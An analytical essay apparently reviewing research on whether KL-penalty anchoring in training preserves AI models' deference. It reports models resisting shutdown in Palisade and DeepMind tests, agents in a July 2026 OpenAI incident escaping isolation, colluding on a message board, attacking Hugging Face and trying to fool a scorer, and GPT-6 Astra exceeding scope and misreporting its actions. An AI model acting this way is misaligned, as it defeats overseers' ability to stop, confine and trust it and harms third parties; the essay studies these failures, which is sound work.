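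Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the 76 tasks to 16 checkpoints from the training of OLMo-3-7B-Think, the reasoning version of OLMo 3 7B. The checkpoints were the SFT model, the DPO model, 13 from within RLVR and the final release.

GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1. The instrumental rate is the share of tasks that scored at least 0.5, so a single task changes it by about 1.3 percentage points. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the same responses. The main results were:

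| Checkpoint | Instrumental rate | 95% confidence interval | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 75.0% |
| DPO | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 64.5% |
| RLVR step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% | 65.8% |
| RLVR step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 55.3% |
| RLVR step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 61.8% |
| RLVR step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% | 77.6% |
| RLVR step 1375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% | 82.9% |
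| Final release | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 88.2% |

The rate seems to have risen at DPO, stayed roughly level until about step 450 and then fallen. Alparslan and colleagues instead describe a rise through DPO and early RLVR to a peak at step 200, followed by a decline. That peak is a single high reading between two much lower ones, and the highest of 13 noisy readings usually overstates the true value.

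Even the rise at DPO is uncertain. Between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, the model began showing instrumental reasoning on 18 tasks and stopped on 8. If each changed task were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8 per cent of the time. Between SFT and the final release, the model began on 3 tasks and stopped on 13. Under the same assumption, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2 per cent of the time. The fall from DPO to the final release is the clearest change, since their confidence intervals don't overlap.

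For the reduction from SFT to the final release, the paper's abstract gives p-values of 0.015 from a paired t-test and 0.03 from a Wilcoxon test, while the body gives 0.009 and 0.02. All four are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the tests were one-sided. Two-sided tests, which allow for a change in either direction, would double the p-values, raising the largest to 0.06.

The average score also fell, from 0.30 to 0.22, but less steeply than the rate, so some responses may have moved from just above the threshold to just below it.

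The researchers tested only two checkpoints of the larger OLMo-3-32B-Think. Its rate fell from 35.5 per cent after SFT (25.0 to 46.1) to 22.4 per cent in the final release (13.2 to 32.9), with p-values of 0.034 and 0.029. This suggests that the rate fell by the end of training, but we can't tell whether it rose first without a checkpoint from after DPO or partway through RLVR.

### Prompt tone and the second judge

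Every checkpoint received the same prompts, so alarming wording could cause the rise and fall only if the model's sensitivity to it changed during training. To test this, Alparslan and colleagues labelled 41 prompts as harmful in tone and 35 as neutral. They also marked prompts that appealed to the social good or presented people as obstacles. Together, these labels explained about 15 per cent of the variation in scores within a checkpoint, and the effect of harmful tone had no consistent direction over training.

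They then trained a classifier to recognise harmful prompts from their scores across the checkpoints and repeatedly removed the pattern it relied on. The classifier's accuracy fell from 75 to 51 per cent, while the average score at every checkpoint stayed the same to three decimal places. The averages would stay the same automatically if the researchers centred the scores before removing the pattern, so this second check may add little to the first.

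A bigger problem is that the judges agreed on only 68.75 per cent of responses on average. Agreement was lowest at the peak and highest in the final release. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that the final model's responses were easier to classify consistently.

A simpler explanation, which the published figures support, is that Gemini flagged almost nothing at any checkpoint. If it flagged no responses, agreement between the judges would equal 100 per cent minus GPT-4o's instrumental rate. Agreement matches that value exactly at 10 of the 16 checkpoints, including SFT and the final release, and nearly matches it at the others. At the SFT checkpoint, the average difference between the two judges' scores is 0.303, the same as GPT-4o's average score, which is what we would expect if Gemini had scored every response zero.

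If so, the rise and fall appear only in GPT-4o's scores, and the 88 per cent agreement at the end doesn't confirm them. GPT-4o may still be right, since a judge that flags nothing can't detect a change. The trajectory depends on one model's judgment until people check a sample of the responses, as the researchers recommend.

### The fall came without a KL penalty

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a constraint keeping the model close to a reference model may help explain their results. OLMo 3 had no such constraint during reinforcement learning. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) write in the technical report, *Olmo 3*, that they removed the KL loss to allow less restricted updates, and that this did not lead to over-optimisation or instability. They did clip updates, which limits how far training pushes a token's probability from its value in a recent copy of the model. But that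 copy is replaced as training goes on, so clipping does not hold the model near the DPO checkpoint.

DPO uses a reference model, so the instrumental rate rose in the anchored stage and fell in the unanchored one. A KL penalty therefore can't explain the fall. The rise shows only that anchored training allowed an increase of 13 points, which is unsurprising because raising a behaviour from 25 to 38 per cent on every prompt would add only about 0.04 nats of KL divergence. It doesn't show that the anchor did harm.

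The rise at DPO doesn't replicate the 2022 finding about RLHF either, because no person chose between the responses in OLMo 3's preference data. For each prompt, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. The DPO model thus learned whatever distinguishes a strong model's reasoning from a weak one's. That might include fuller and more strategic plans, which would give a judge more to flag.

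The RLVR stage also used rewards that were not strictly verifiable. About a fifth of its roughly 105,000 prompts were general chat, for which another language model graded the response, sometimes without a reference answer. One source of those chats included political debates. The grader may have rewarded agreement directly, which could help explain why Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most in its final stage. If the two studies tested comparable versions of the model, the same stage raised sycophancy and lowered instrumental reasoning, so neither could serve as a proxy for the other.

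### Why the rate may have fallen

Alparslan and colleagues point out that rewarding a model for correct mathematics or working code gives it little direct incentive to gather resources, protect itself or deceive anyone. That is a good reason to expect the rate not to rise, but it doesn't explain why the rate fell by more than two-thirds from its level after DPO.

The model's disposition may have changed. The reinforcement learning stage rewarded precise instruction following, and the model's score on IFEval, a test of that skill, rose from 75.9 to 88.2. A model that follows its instructions closely may add fewer plans of its own. The developers' general safety score also rose, from 67.7 to 70.7, but this is weak support for a change in disposition because the score had also risen slightly at DPO, when the instrumental rate went up.

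If the change was real, it probably depended on which behaviour was rewarded. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment with text-based social games in which language models fine-tuned to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. They also warn that penalising visible power-seeking can reward less visible forms, because power often leads to outcomes that people reward. A model could therefore become less likely to say it would seek power without behaving any differently. This is especially a concern for tasks about strategically appearing aligned, because a model that had become better at appearing aligned would also score lower.

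RLVR may instead have narrowed the range of responses. Alparslan and colleagues note that it can concentrate probability on solutions the model already had, which would make instrumental responses rarer without removing the model's ability to produce them. This is hard to check with their method, because they scored only one response per task, generated by always choosing the most probable next token. Suppose a model would reason instrumentally in 55 per cent of sampled responses to a task before training and 45 per cent afterwards. The single scored response could switch from instrumental to non-instrumental even though the tendency had fallen by only 10 percentage points. Sampling many responses per task would show how much the probability had changed.

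The length limit may matter as much as either. The researchers stopped every response at 1,024 tokens, but OLMo-3-7B-Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the OLMo 3 reasoning models' responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens during reinforcement learning. GPT-4o may often have received only the opening of the reasoning, with no decision. A response that raised the idea of avoiding shutdown could count as instrumental even if the model would have rejected the idea 2,000 tokens later. One that only restated the problem before the cutoff would not count, whatever the model would have decided.

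The 1,024-token limit was the same at every checkpoint, so it could produce a trend only if the openings of the responses changed during training. Ettinger and colleagues report that responses first became slightly shorter during reinforcement learning and then slowly lengthened, roughly the opposite of the pattern in the instrumental rate. That may be a coincidence, since those lengths come from training prompts and were far above 1,024 tokens throughout. The developers' evaluations allowed up to 32,768 tokens. Repeating the 76 tasks at that limit, with separate scores for the reasoning and the final answer, would show whether the instrumental rate still falls.

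## Do trained models accept shutdown and stay within their instructions in practice?

Leading models usually accept shutdown when their instructions clearly put it above the task. When the instructions don't make the priority clear, some of the most capable models keep working. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also went far outside their assigned tasks even though the limits were clear. The models could take actions in all these cases, unlike in the tests of stated preferences. But the developers don't publish the anchor or penalty weight used to train these models, so the cases show how heavily trained models behave without showing what effect a KL penalty had.

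### Thirteen models and a list of maths problems

Schlatter and colleagues (2026), of the non-profit Palisade Research, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. A model had to run a command to receive each new problem. Partway through, it received a notice that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

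Thorstad finds these rates unsurprising, because the models had been told to finish the problems and had no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt them. The researchers then added an instruction to allow shutdown. Resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. With a clearer instruction to shut down even if this interfered with the current task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its rate dropped to 2 per cent only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". The 67 per cent figure is the hardest to attribute to misunderstanding, because that instruction directly addressed the conflict between shutting down and finishing the task.

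To know how far training moved a model that often resists, we would need to run the same test on its reference model. Suppose a model resists in 90 per cent of runs on this prompt. If its reference model already resisted in 80 per cent, the change needs only about 0.04 nats of KL divergence, which even a tight anchor would allow. If the reference model resisted in 1 per cent, the change needs at least 3.8 nats, so the anchor was loose, absent or seldom applied to prompts like this one.

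### The Google DeepMind re-test

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the Palisade test and concluded that models resisted shutdown because the instructions were unclear. They rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and required the model to submit all its answers at the end, so an early shutdown meant failing the task. They ran each version 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately after the shutdown notice.

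| What the model was told | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

Gemini often tried to submit its answers early or save its work. This test counted those attempts as non-compliance, so the 7 per cent compliance rate doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of runs. Palisade's test counted only successful sabotage.

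The instructions that gave shutdown precedence also specified that models should comply by continuing to ask for problems. Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, apparently as a way of accepting the shutdown. With the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent after zero failures in 1,000 runs, or about 0.6 per cent after zero in 500. The researchers don't claim that their wording would work in other settings.

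Whenever Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or at least not losing its progress. It also often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. This happened in 33 per cent of non-compliant runs without a warning in the instructions, and in 89 per cent of the smaller number of non-compliant runs with one. A commenter on the post thought the warning was already clear enough, since someone told to let a visitor take their pen during a maths quiz would not try to hide the pen. A reply compared the situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game early may assume that the announcement is part of the puzzle.

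Google DeepMind did not test GPT-5 or Grok 4. Leaving out GPT-5 hardly matters, since Palisade's simpler instruction had already removed its resistance, but Grok 4 is the model whose resistance is hardest to explain as a misunderstanding. The DeepMind researchers also tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their environment and found that these worked less well than their own. They conclude that behaviour in this test depends too much on wording to reveal a mild preference for self-preservation. This sensitivity is also a practical problem for operators, because a sensible instruction to allow shutdown may fail where a slightly different one would have worked.

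A member of the Palisade team has since replied that the two groups mostly agree. According to the reply, Palisade never claimed that the models had a general wish to survive, and attributes much of the resistance to a drive to complete tasks. The team member disputes only that giving shutdown precedence eliminates resistance in every model. They also warn that a determined researcher can find a prompt that removes almost any single behaviour, but that finding one doesn't explain why the behaviour occurs or when it will return.

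### How far the results generalise

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but he objects to using this as evidence that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He points out that the task involved no serious harm and that one study of one task can't support a broad conclusion. Most of the resistance came from Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky, and the DeepMind results suggest that clearer requests would reduce resistance further.

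Thorstad's first two points seem right. The third holds only for runs with an instruction to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. He suggests that the results for the twelve other models might count against widespread resistance, but those twelve include o3 and GPT-5. The runs without the instruction matter because an operator who needs to stop an agent may not have foreseen the need when writing its instructions.

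The absence of catastrophe matters less for the hope about human text than for Thorstad's argument. A person doing sums for an employer would normally stop if told that the session was about to end. If the models had kept that habit from pretraining, we would expect to see it on a task this trivial, where little is lost by stopping. Their suspicion that the task was a puzzle partly explains why they didn't stop, since people also behave differently in a game.

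### Unwilling or confused

Two explanations of the resistance to shutdown remain. The model may fail to identify which instruction has priority, or it may identify it correctly and continue anyway. The second explanation doesn't require a drive to survive, because a drive to finish the task would be enough.

Removing resistance with a clearer instruction doesn't settle which explanation is right. A commenter under the DeepMind post argued that the models may well recognise that staying on helps them finish the task, but give an explicit order more weight. On this view, the models are still reluctant to shut down and could resist again wherever nobody thought to give the order. The commenter expected this reluctance to grow as developers train models on longer tasks.

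One of the researchers replied that a model might avoid shutdown for either of two reasons. It might have a task that shutdown would stop it from finishing, or training might have made it preserve itself whatever its task. He thought the first reason was enough to explain all the results and was much less worrying, because developers could then add a rule to every prompt that being turned off takes priority. The commenter thought the distinction made little difference to the danger, since a model that concludes in each session that shutdown would hinder its goal will behave much like one with a lasting drive to preserve itself.

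They disagree mostly about whether developers can control a model's goals by writing them down. The researcher conceded that a general statement such as "your real goal is to obey the intent of the user" would not have removed the resistance, because the user's intent is unclear to the model in such a strange situation.

Researchers could test whether a model that keeps working is confused or unwilling to shut down by instructing it to ignore the shutdown notice and finish the maths. A confused model should err in both directions, so it should sometimes shut down anyway, whereas an unwilling model should err mainly towards continuing. Researchers could also give the original prompt to separate copies of the model and ask which instruction has priority. If the copies nearly always answer "shutdown" while the model in the test keeps working, confusion is a poor explanation.

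The existing variations are a better test of a survival motive than of attachment to the task. Telling Gemini that a newer model would replace it raised the stakes for survival but did not change its behaviour. However, the same instructions told it not to worry about the maths, so it had little reason to stay attached to the task. Letting it finish before shutting down also removed the conflict between completing the task and shutting down.

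Another commenter proposed replacing the maths with a goal the model had learned through fine-tuning. The shutdown instruction would be just as clear, but the competing goal would be in the model's weights, where a prompt can't simply remove it. Someone replying to the post predicted that the model would resist more strongly. This version comes closest to the concern about optimisation, because it tests whether the model still defers when doing so conflicts with something training has rewarded.

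### The July 2026 incident

Instructions limit what a model may do as well as when it must stop. In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult cybersecurity tasks, with fewer safeguards than it uses for customers. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they communicated with each other, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

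*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way.

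Unclear instructions explain much less here than in the maths test. Under the instructions, an agent had to use one specified flaw in the target program and would fail if it used another approach. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was unethical and out of scope but joined it because they expected it to help the group. There is also little sign of a drive to survive, as some agents risked failing or ending their own runs to gather information for others.

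Some of the agents deferred to each other. OpenAI describes one that stopped because it doubted that it should run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. Deference to oversight depends on who gives the instructions, so a general willingness to follow instructions is no substitute for it. A few agents refused to take part, including one that reasoned that the activity was "clearly unethical."

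OpenAI reports that attempts to probe the limits of the environment became more common during a reinforcement learning run that contributed to the research model. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made similar conduct more likely in the test. OpenAI does not mention a KL penalty or a reference model in this account. It also redacted some details about the model's training from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

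A KL anchor might not have helped much, because impossible tasks are the extreme case of the pass/fail trade described earlier. If breaking the rules earns 1 and following them always earns 0, the optimum at β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of breaking them by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. OpenAI is instead changing the reward by expanding its use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

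The model's behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, running the model with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but it also means that good behaviour in ChatGPT is weak evidence of how the same model will behave elsewhere.

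The controllability failures in this incident were mostly in confinement and detection. An internal team had noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but OpenAI's security alert came only on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then began stopping the test runs, and its account mentions no resistance.

### The GPT-6 Astra models

OpenAI says that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra carried out more unauthorised attacks. In AISI's simulated tests, described in Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an attack on a software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, Astra continued after being told explicitly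 that anything not listed was out of scope.

These findings may be compatible. AISI counted completed attacks, so a more capable model could score higher even if it was no more willing to start one. AISI also ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have realised it was in a simulation. But greater capability doesn't explain why Astra sometimes went ahead with an action it had reasoned was out of scope, on the grounds that it seemed harmless or nobody had expressly forbidden it.

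On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back, and it sometimes misreported its actions.

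Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it remains difficult to train an agent that pushes through obstacles and still keeps within its permitted scope. Rewarding persistence may also have made overstepping more common, but OpenAI has not yet established what caused the regression.

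## What happens when the strength or the target of the anchor is changed?

A stronger KL penalty can protect traits that training would otherwise damage. In one set of fine-tuning experiments, it cut broadly harmful behaviour by about 90 per cent, but the same setting prevented the model from learning some harmless tasks. Researchers have also changed the target, roughly halving sycophantic answers in three models by anchoring each one to the answer it would have given without the user's opinion in the prompt. However, none of the studies reviewed here varies the penalty weight and measures sycophancy, shutdown preferences or instruction-following, and none measures deference to oversight at all.

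### What a sweep can show

If a model still accepts correction after RLHF with a KL penalty, the penalty may have preserved this willingness. But perhaps the reward never favoured resistance, or training was too short to change much. To separate these explanations, researchers have to train several copies of one model on the same data and reward, changing only the penalty's strength, β. A single run could easily mislead them. OLMo 3's instrumental reasoning, for example, became rarer during reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. If the developers had kept the penalty, it might well have seemed responsible for the decline.

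After the same number of training steps, a run with a larger β has usually moved less far from the reference model, so it keeps more of that model's behaviour, including the faults that training was meant to fix. It is fairer to compare runs at the same reward or the same KL divergence. If a penalised run looks no better than an unpenalised one at the same KL divergence, the developer could have got the same result by stopping the unpenalised run sooner.

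### A penalty or an early stop

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made this comparison for answer quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They tested how far a developer can optimise against an imperfect reward model before quality falls. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then took GPT-3 models that had already been through SFT, optimised them against a proxy, and tracked the gold score.

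The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

Best-of-N: R = d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · ln d)

Here a and b are fitted constants with different values for each method, and R is zero for the starting model. The gold score returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL at its peak on the reinforcement learning curve, and at four times on the best-of-N curve. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000.

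Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked at a higher KL and reached a higher value. The size of the language model mattered less, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for a comparable change in the gold score, so a KL budget that suits one method is a poor guide to what suits the other.

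Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but they varied the penalty's weight in a separate set of runs, using a language model and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as early stopping would. At a given KL distance from the starting model, it also raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score, which widened the gap between apparent and actual quality. The researchers warn that other training settings could change this result.

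Anchoring each training step to the previous step's model can have the same effect as a weaker anchor to the original model. Suppose that each step maximises reward r minus 10 times the KL from the previous step's model. Each step then multiplies every response's probability by exp(r/10) and rescales. After 20 steps the combined factor is exp(2r), the same factor that a single KL penalty of β = 0.5 towards the original model gives at its optimum. PPO takes roughly this kind of step, because it limits how far each update moves from a recent copy of the model.

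If the same holds for deference, the penalty gives developers a convenient way to stop training in time, but it doesn't preserve more deference at a given KL. This is an extrapolation, because the gold model scored general answer quality on ordinary instructions. A developer who never tests for deference would also have no reason to stop training when it starts to fall.

Later work has extended the curves but still measures the same trait. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters,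 and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula relates performance to the KL budget and the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, and explains 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

### General skill

How far a model moves from its starting point seems to predict how much of its old skills it loses. The best evidence comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, some with SFT and others with reinforcement learning. They then tested skills unrelated to the new task. Where the two methods did equally well on the new task, the reinforcement learning models had kept more of their old skills. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so this evidence supports staying close to the starting model but not the penalty itself.

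The KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on prompts from the new task, explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. The figure of 96 per cent that Lambert quotes comes from a toy experiment in which a small network learned to sort handwritten digits into odd and even and gradually lost its ability to recognise items of clothing. Both figures use the KL with the two models swapped from their usual order. In the toy experiment, the KL in the usual order explained 93 per cent.

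The toy experiment also helps separate the effect of distance from that of training method. The task only required labels to be correctly odd or even, so many labellings were correct, and the researchers could calculate the one closest to the network's existing behaviour. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that reinforcement learning preserved skills because it moved the model less.

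A small KL on the training prompts went with small losses elsewhere, which is encouraging for prompts that never come up in training. But the skills were lost as a side effect, since the reward didn't penalize those skills. A model may instead lose deference because resisting earns more reward, in which case training selects for the loss. IFEval, one of the six language benchmarks, tests instruction-following, but only with requests such as a particular format or length. It doesn't test whether a model respects a limit that stops it from finishing a task.

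### Refusal of harmful requests

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, asked whether RLVR on mathematics and code makes models more willing to answer harmful requests. Their theory uses the same covariance as the theorem on sycophancy. If success at the task is statistically independent of safety across the reference model's possible lines of reasoning, the optimum is exactly as safe as the reference. If not, they prove a limit on the change:

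|safety rate of π_opt − safety rate of π_ref| ≤ √χ²(π_opt ‖ π_ref)

The χ² divergence is the average, over the reference model's responses, of the squared relative change in probability. It gives only a weak bound on how much the safety rate can change. Suppose 90 per cent of the reference model's responses pass a test and training removes nearly all the failures. The bound then allows the safety rate to change by 33 percentage points. If only half of the responses pass, it allows a change of 100 points, so it provides no guarantee.

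The experiments compared six RLVR models and two SFT models with the models they started from, using five sets of harmful requests and an automatic classifier to judge the responses. The share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points on average after RLVR and rose by about 25 points after SFT. The two SFT models came from other developers and were trained on different data, so the training method was not the only difference.

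Some losses in safety are also not visible in the RLVR average. On BeaverTails, which has 1,000 prompts and is the largest of the five sets, harmful responses became more common in four of the six models. The biggest rise was in the 32-billion-parameter model, from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent. The other two models, both versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gave fewer harmful responses, but they had much more room to improve because their rate before RLVR was 62.6 per cent.

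Cho and colleagues conclude that KL-regularised RLVR preserves safety when the reward is largely unrelated to unsafe responses, but they did not test what the KL penalty contributed. In the models they trained themselves, the penalty's weight was only 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter size and 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter size. With a pass/fail reward, even the larger weight would multiply the odds of passing by e¹⁰⁰⁰ at the optimum, so the penalty can hardly have restrained training. Safety more likely changed so little because they stopped training early and because reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model anyway. Comparing the two sizes cannot isolate the penalty's effect, because the weight changed only along with model size.

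Even an unambiguous result would have been evidence about refusal, not deference. A model can refuse every harmful request from a user and still ignore an operator's order to stop. Refusing means not following an instruction, so training that strengthens refusal does not necessarily make a model more deferential.

### Emergent misalignment and the cost to learning

Models fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task sometimes become harmful in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may recommend self-harm when someone asks an everyday question. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) tested whether a company that lets customers fine-tune its models could prevent this by adding a KL penalty to SFT, with the safety-trained model from before the customer's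 fine-tuning as the reference.

This study does vary the penalty weight, from 0.01 to 1. The weight multiplies a KL measured on the training examples and competes with the SFT loss, so its values aren't comparable with β in RLHF. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four sets of subtly harmful answers. They then put 24 open-ended questions to it, along with separate questions from the training domain. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. At a weight of 0.1, the share of misaligned responses changed as follows:

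| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, with penalty | Training domain, no penalty | Training domain, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The KL penalty cut general misalignment by at least 90 per cent on every dataset, and results for a 32-billion-parameter model were similar. Of all these results, this is the most direct evidence that a KL penalty can protect a disposition, though each score comes from a single run. The protected trait is broad, roughly whether the model gives answers that a judge finds harmful or malicious, and the questions did not test whether the model accepts correction or shutdown.

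The narrow habit weakened as well, because the penalty applies to any change. Kaczér and colleagues consider this a drawback, since a customer may have a legitimate reason to train unusual behaviour. They also built a harmless task in which arithmetic symbols swap meanings, which contradicts what the model had already learned. Ordinary SFT raised accuracy on the task's three harder levels from about zero to between 30 and 38 per cent, but with the penalty the model learned nothing on any of them.

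Starting from zero can't be the whole reason, because the model also began at zero on questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, and there it reached 44.6 per cent with the penalty and 41.6 per cent without. The penalty may mainly block changes that go against a strong habit. Correcting a model through further training often means reversing a habit, so an anchor strong enough to protect deference could also make it harder for developers to remove a trained-in fault, unless they loosen the anchor for that purpose.

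Kaczér and colleagues also tried the penalty in reinforcement learning, on school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 66.3 per cent before training and 90.7 per cent after training without a penalty. Accuracy was lower with stronger penalties: 87.7 per cent at β = 0.1, 78.3 per cent at β = 0.3 and 61.3 per cent at β = 1. At β = 1 the average reward also ended below its starting level, which can't happen at the exact optimum, so imperfect training must account for part of the drop in accuracy. The researchers measured only mathematics and reward in these runs, so the results don't establish what a stronger penalty preserves.

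An alternative defence to the KL penalty was to mix in 5 per cent of ordinary, well-behaved examples, chosen because misaligned models gave them especially low probability. This cut general misalignment by about 94 per cent, and the model could still learn both the harmless tasks and the narrow habits. Earlier work cited in the paper also found that the penalty is fragile, because misalignment spreads again after a little training without it.

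### Anchoring to a different answer

A developer can also keep the penalty but change what the model has to stay close to. Lambert describes an early case, OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training objective included a bonus for continuing to predict pretraining text well. This anchors the model directly to human writing, so it comes closer to the original hope than a penalty for moving away from the SFT model does. OpenAI added the bonus to protect general skill, after scores on public language benchmarks fell.

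Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed the prompt that the reference model sees. Their reference is a frozen copy of the same starting model. The model in training receives a multiple-choice question with a remark such as "THE ANSWER IS C", where C is wrong, while the reference receives the question without the remark. Training then minimises

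KL(π(· | question with remark) ‖ π_ref(· | question alone))

The model responds to a question that contains a biasing remark, and the reference scores each token of that response using the same question without the remark. These scores are the only reward. A model that reached the minimum KL divergence would answer the biased question exactly as the starting model answers the neutral one. An ordinary KL penalty gives both models the same prompt, so it would preserve any sycophancy the starting model had.

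Han and colleagues trained three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters on about 14,000 pairs of prompts and tested them on 6,000 others. Training reduced the rate at which the models chose the user's wrong answer from 10.9 to 18.1 per cent to 6.7 to 8.6 per cent. Most of the remaining wrong choices were probably ordinary errors, because the user's remark now raised the rate by only 1 to 3 percentage points. SFT on the reference model's answers to the neutral questions worked less well, leaving rates of 6.7 to 12.9 per cent. It also lowered one model's scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, whereas the new method kept that model within about 7 points of its starting scores.

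The same approach made models better at refusing harmful requests disguised as fiction or role-play. The reference received the plain request, which it already refused. In a third test, the reference's prompt included a safety fact, such as the danger of giving whole cherry tomatoes to a small child, and the model being trained learned to mention such facts unprompted. So the anchor can hold a model to behaviour that it would otherwise show only with a better prompt, provided such a prompt exists. Han and colleagues note that the method teaches the model nothing new and depends on the reference behaving well.

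The sycophancy results don't show whether a model accepts valid corrections. Every user remark in the training data and the test promoted a wrong answer, so a model could score well by learning to disregard whatever users assert, as it could under a penalty on all agreement.

A developer could try the method on deference to oversight. Gemini accepted shutdown far more reliably when its instructions clearly gave shutdown precedence. A frozen copy of a model given such instructions could serve as the reference for training a copy without them. None of the studies reviewed here tested this, and the result might not carry over to tasks where stopping loses more reward.

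### Recipes that anchor to a recent copy

Many developers of reasoning models and agents have dropped the fixed reference to get faster improvement or higher reward. Lambert adds that the KL penalty is less needed when rewards are checkable, because these are much harder to over-optimise than reward models.

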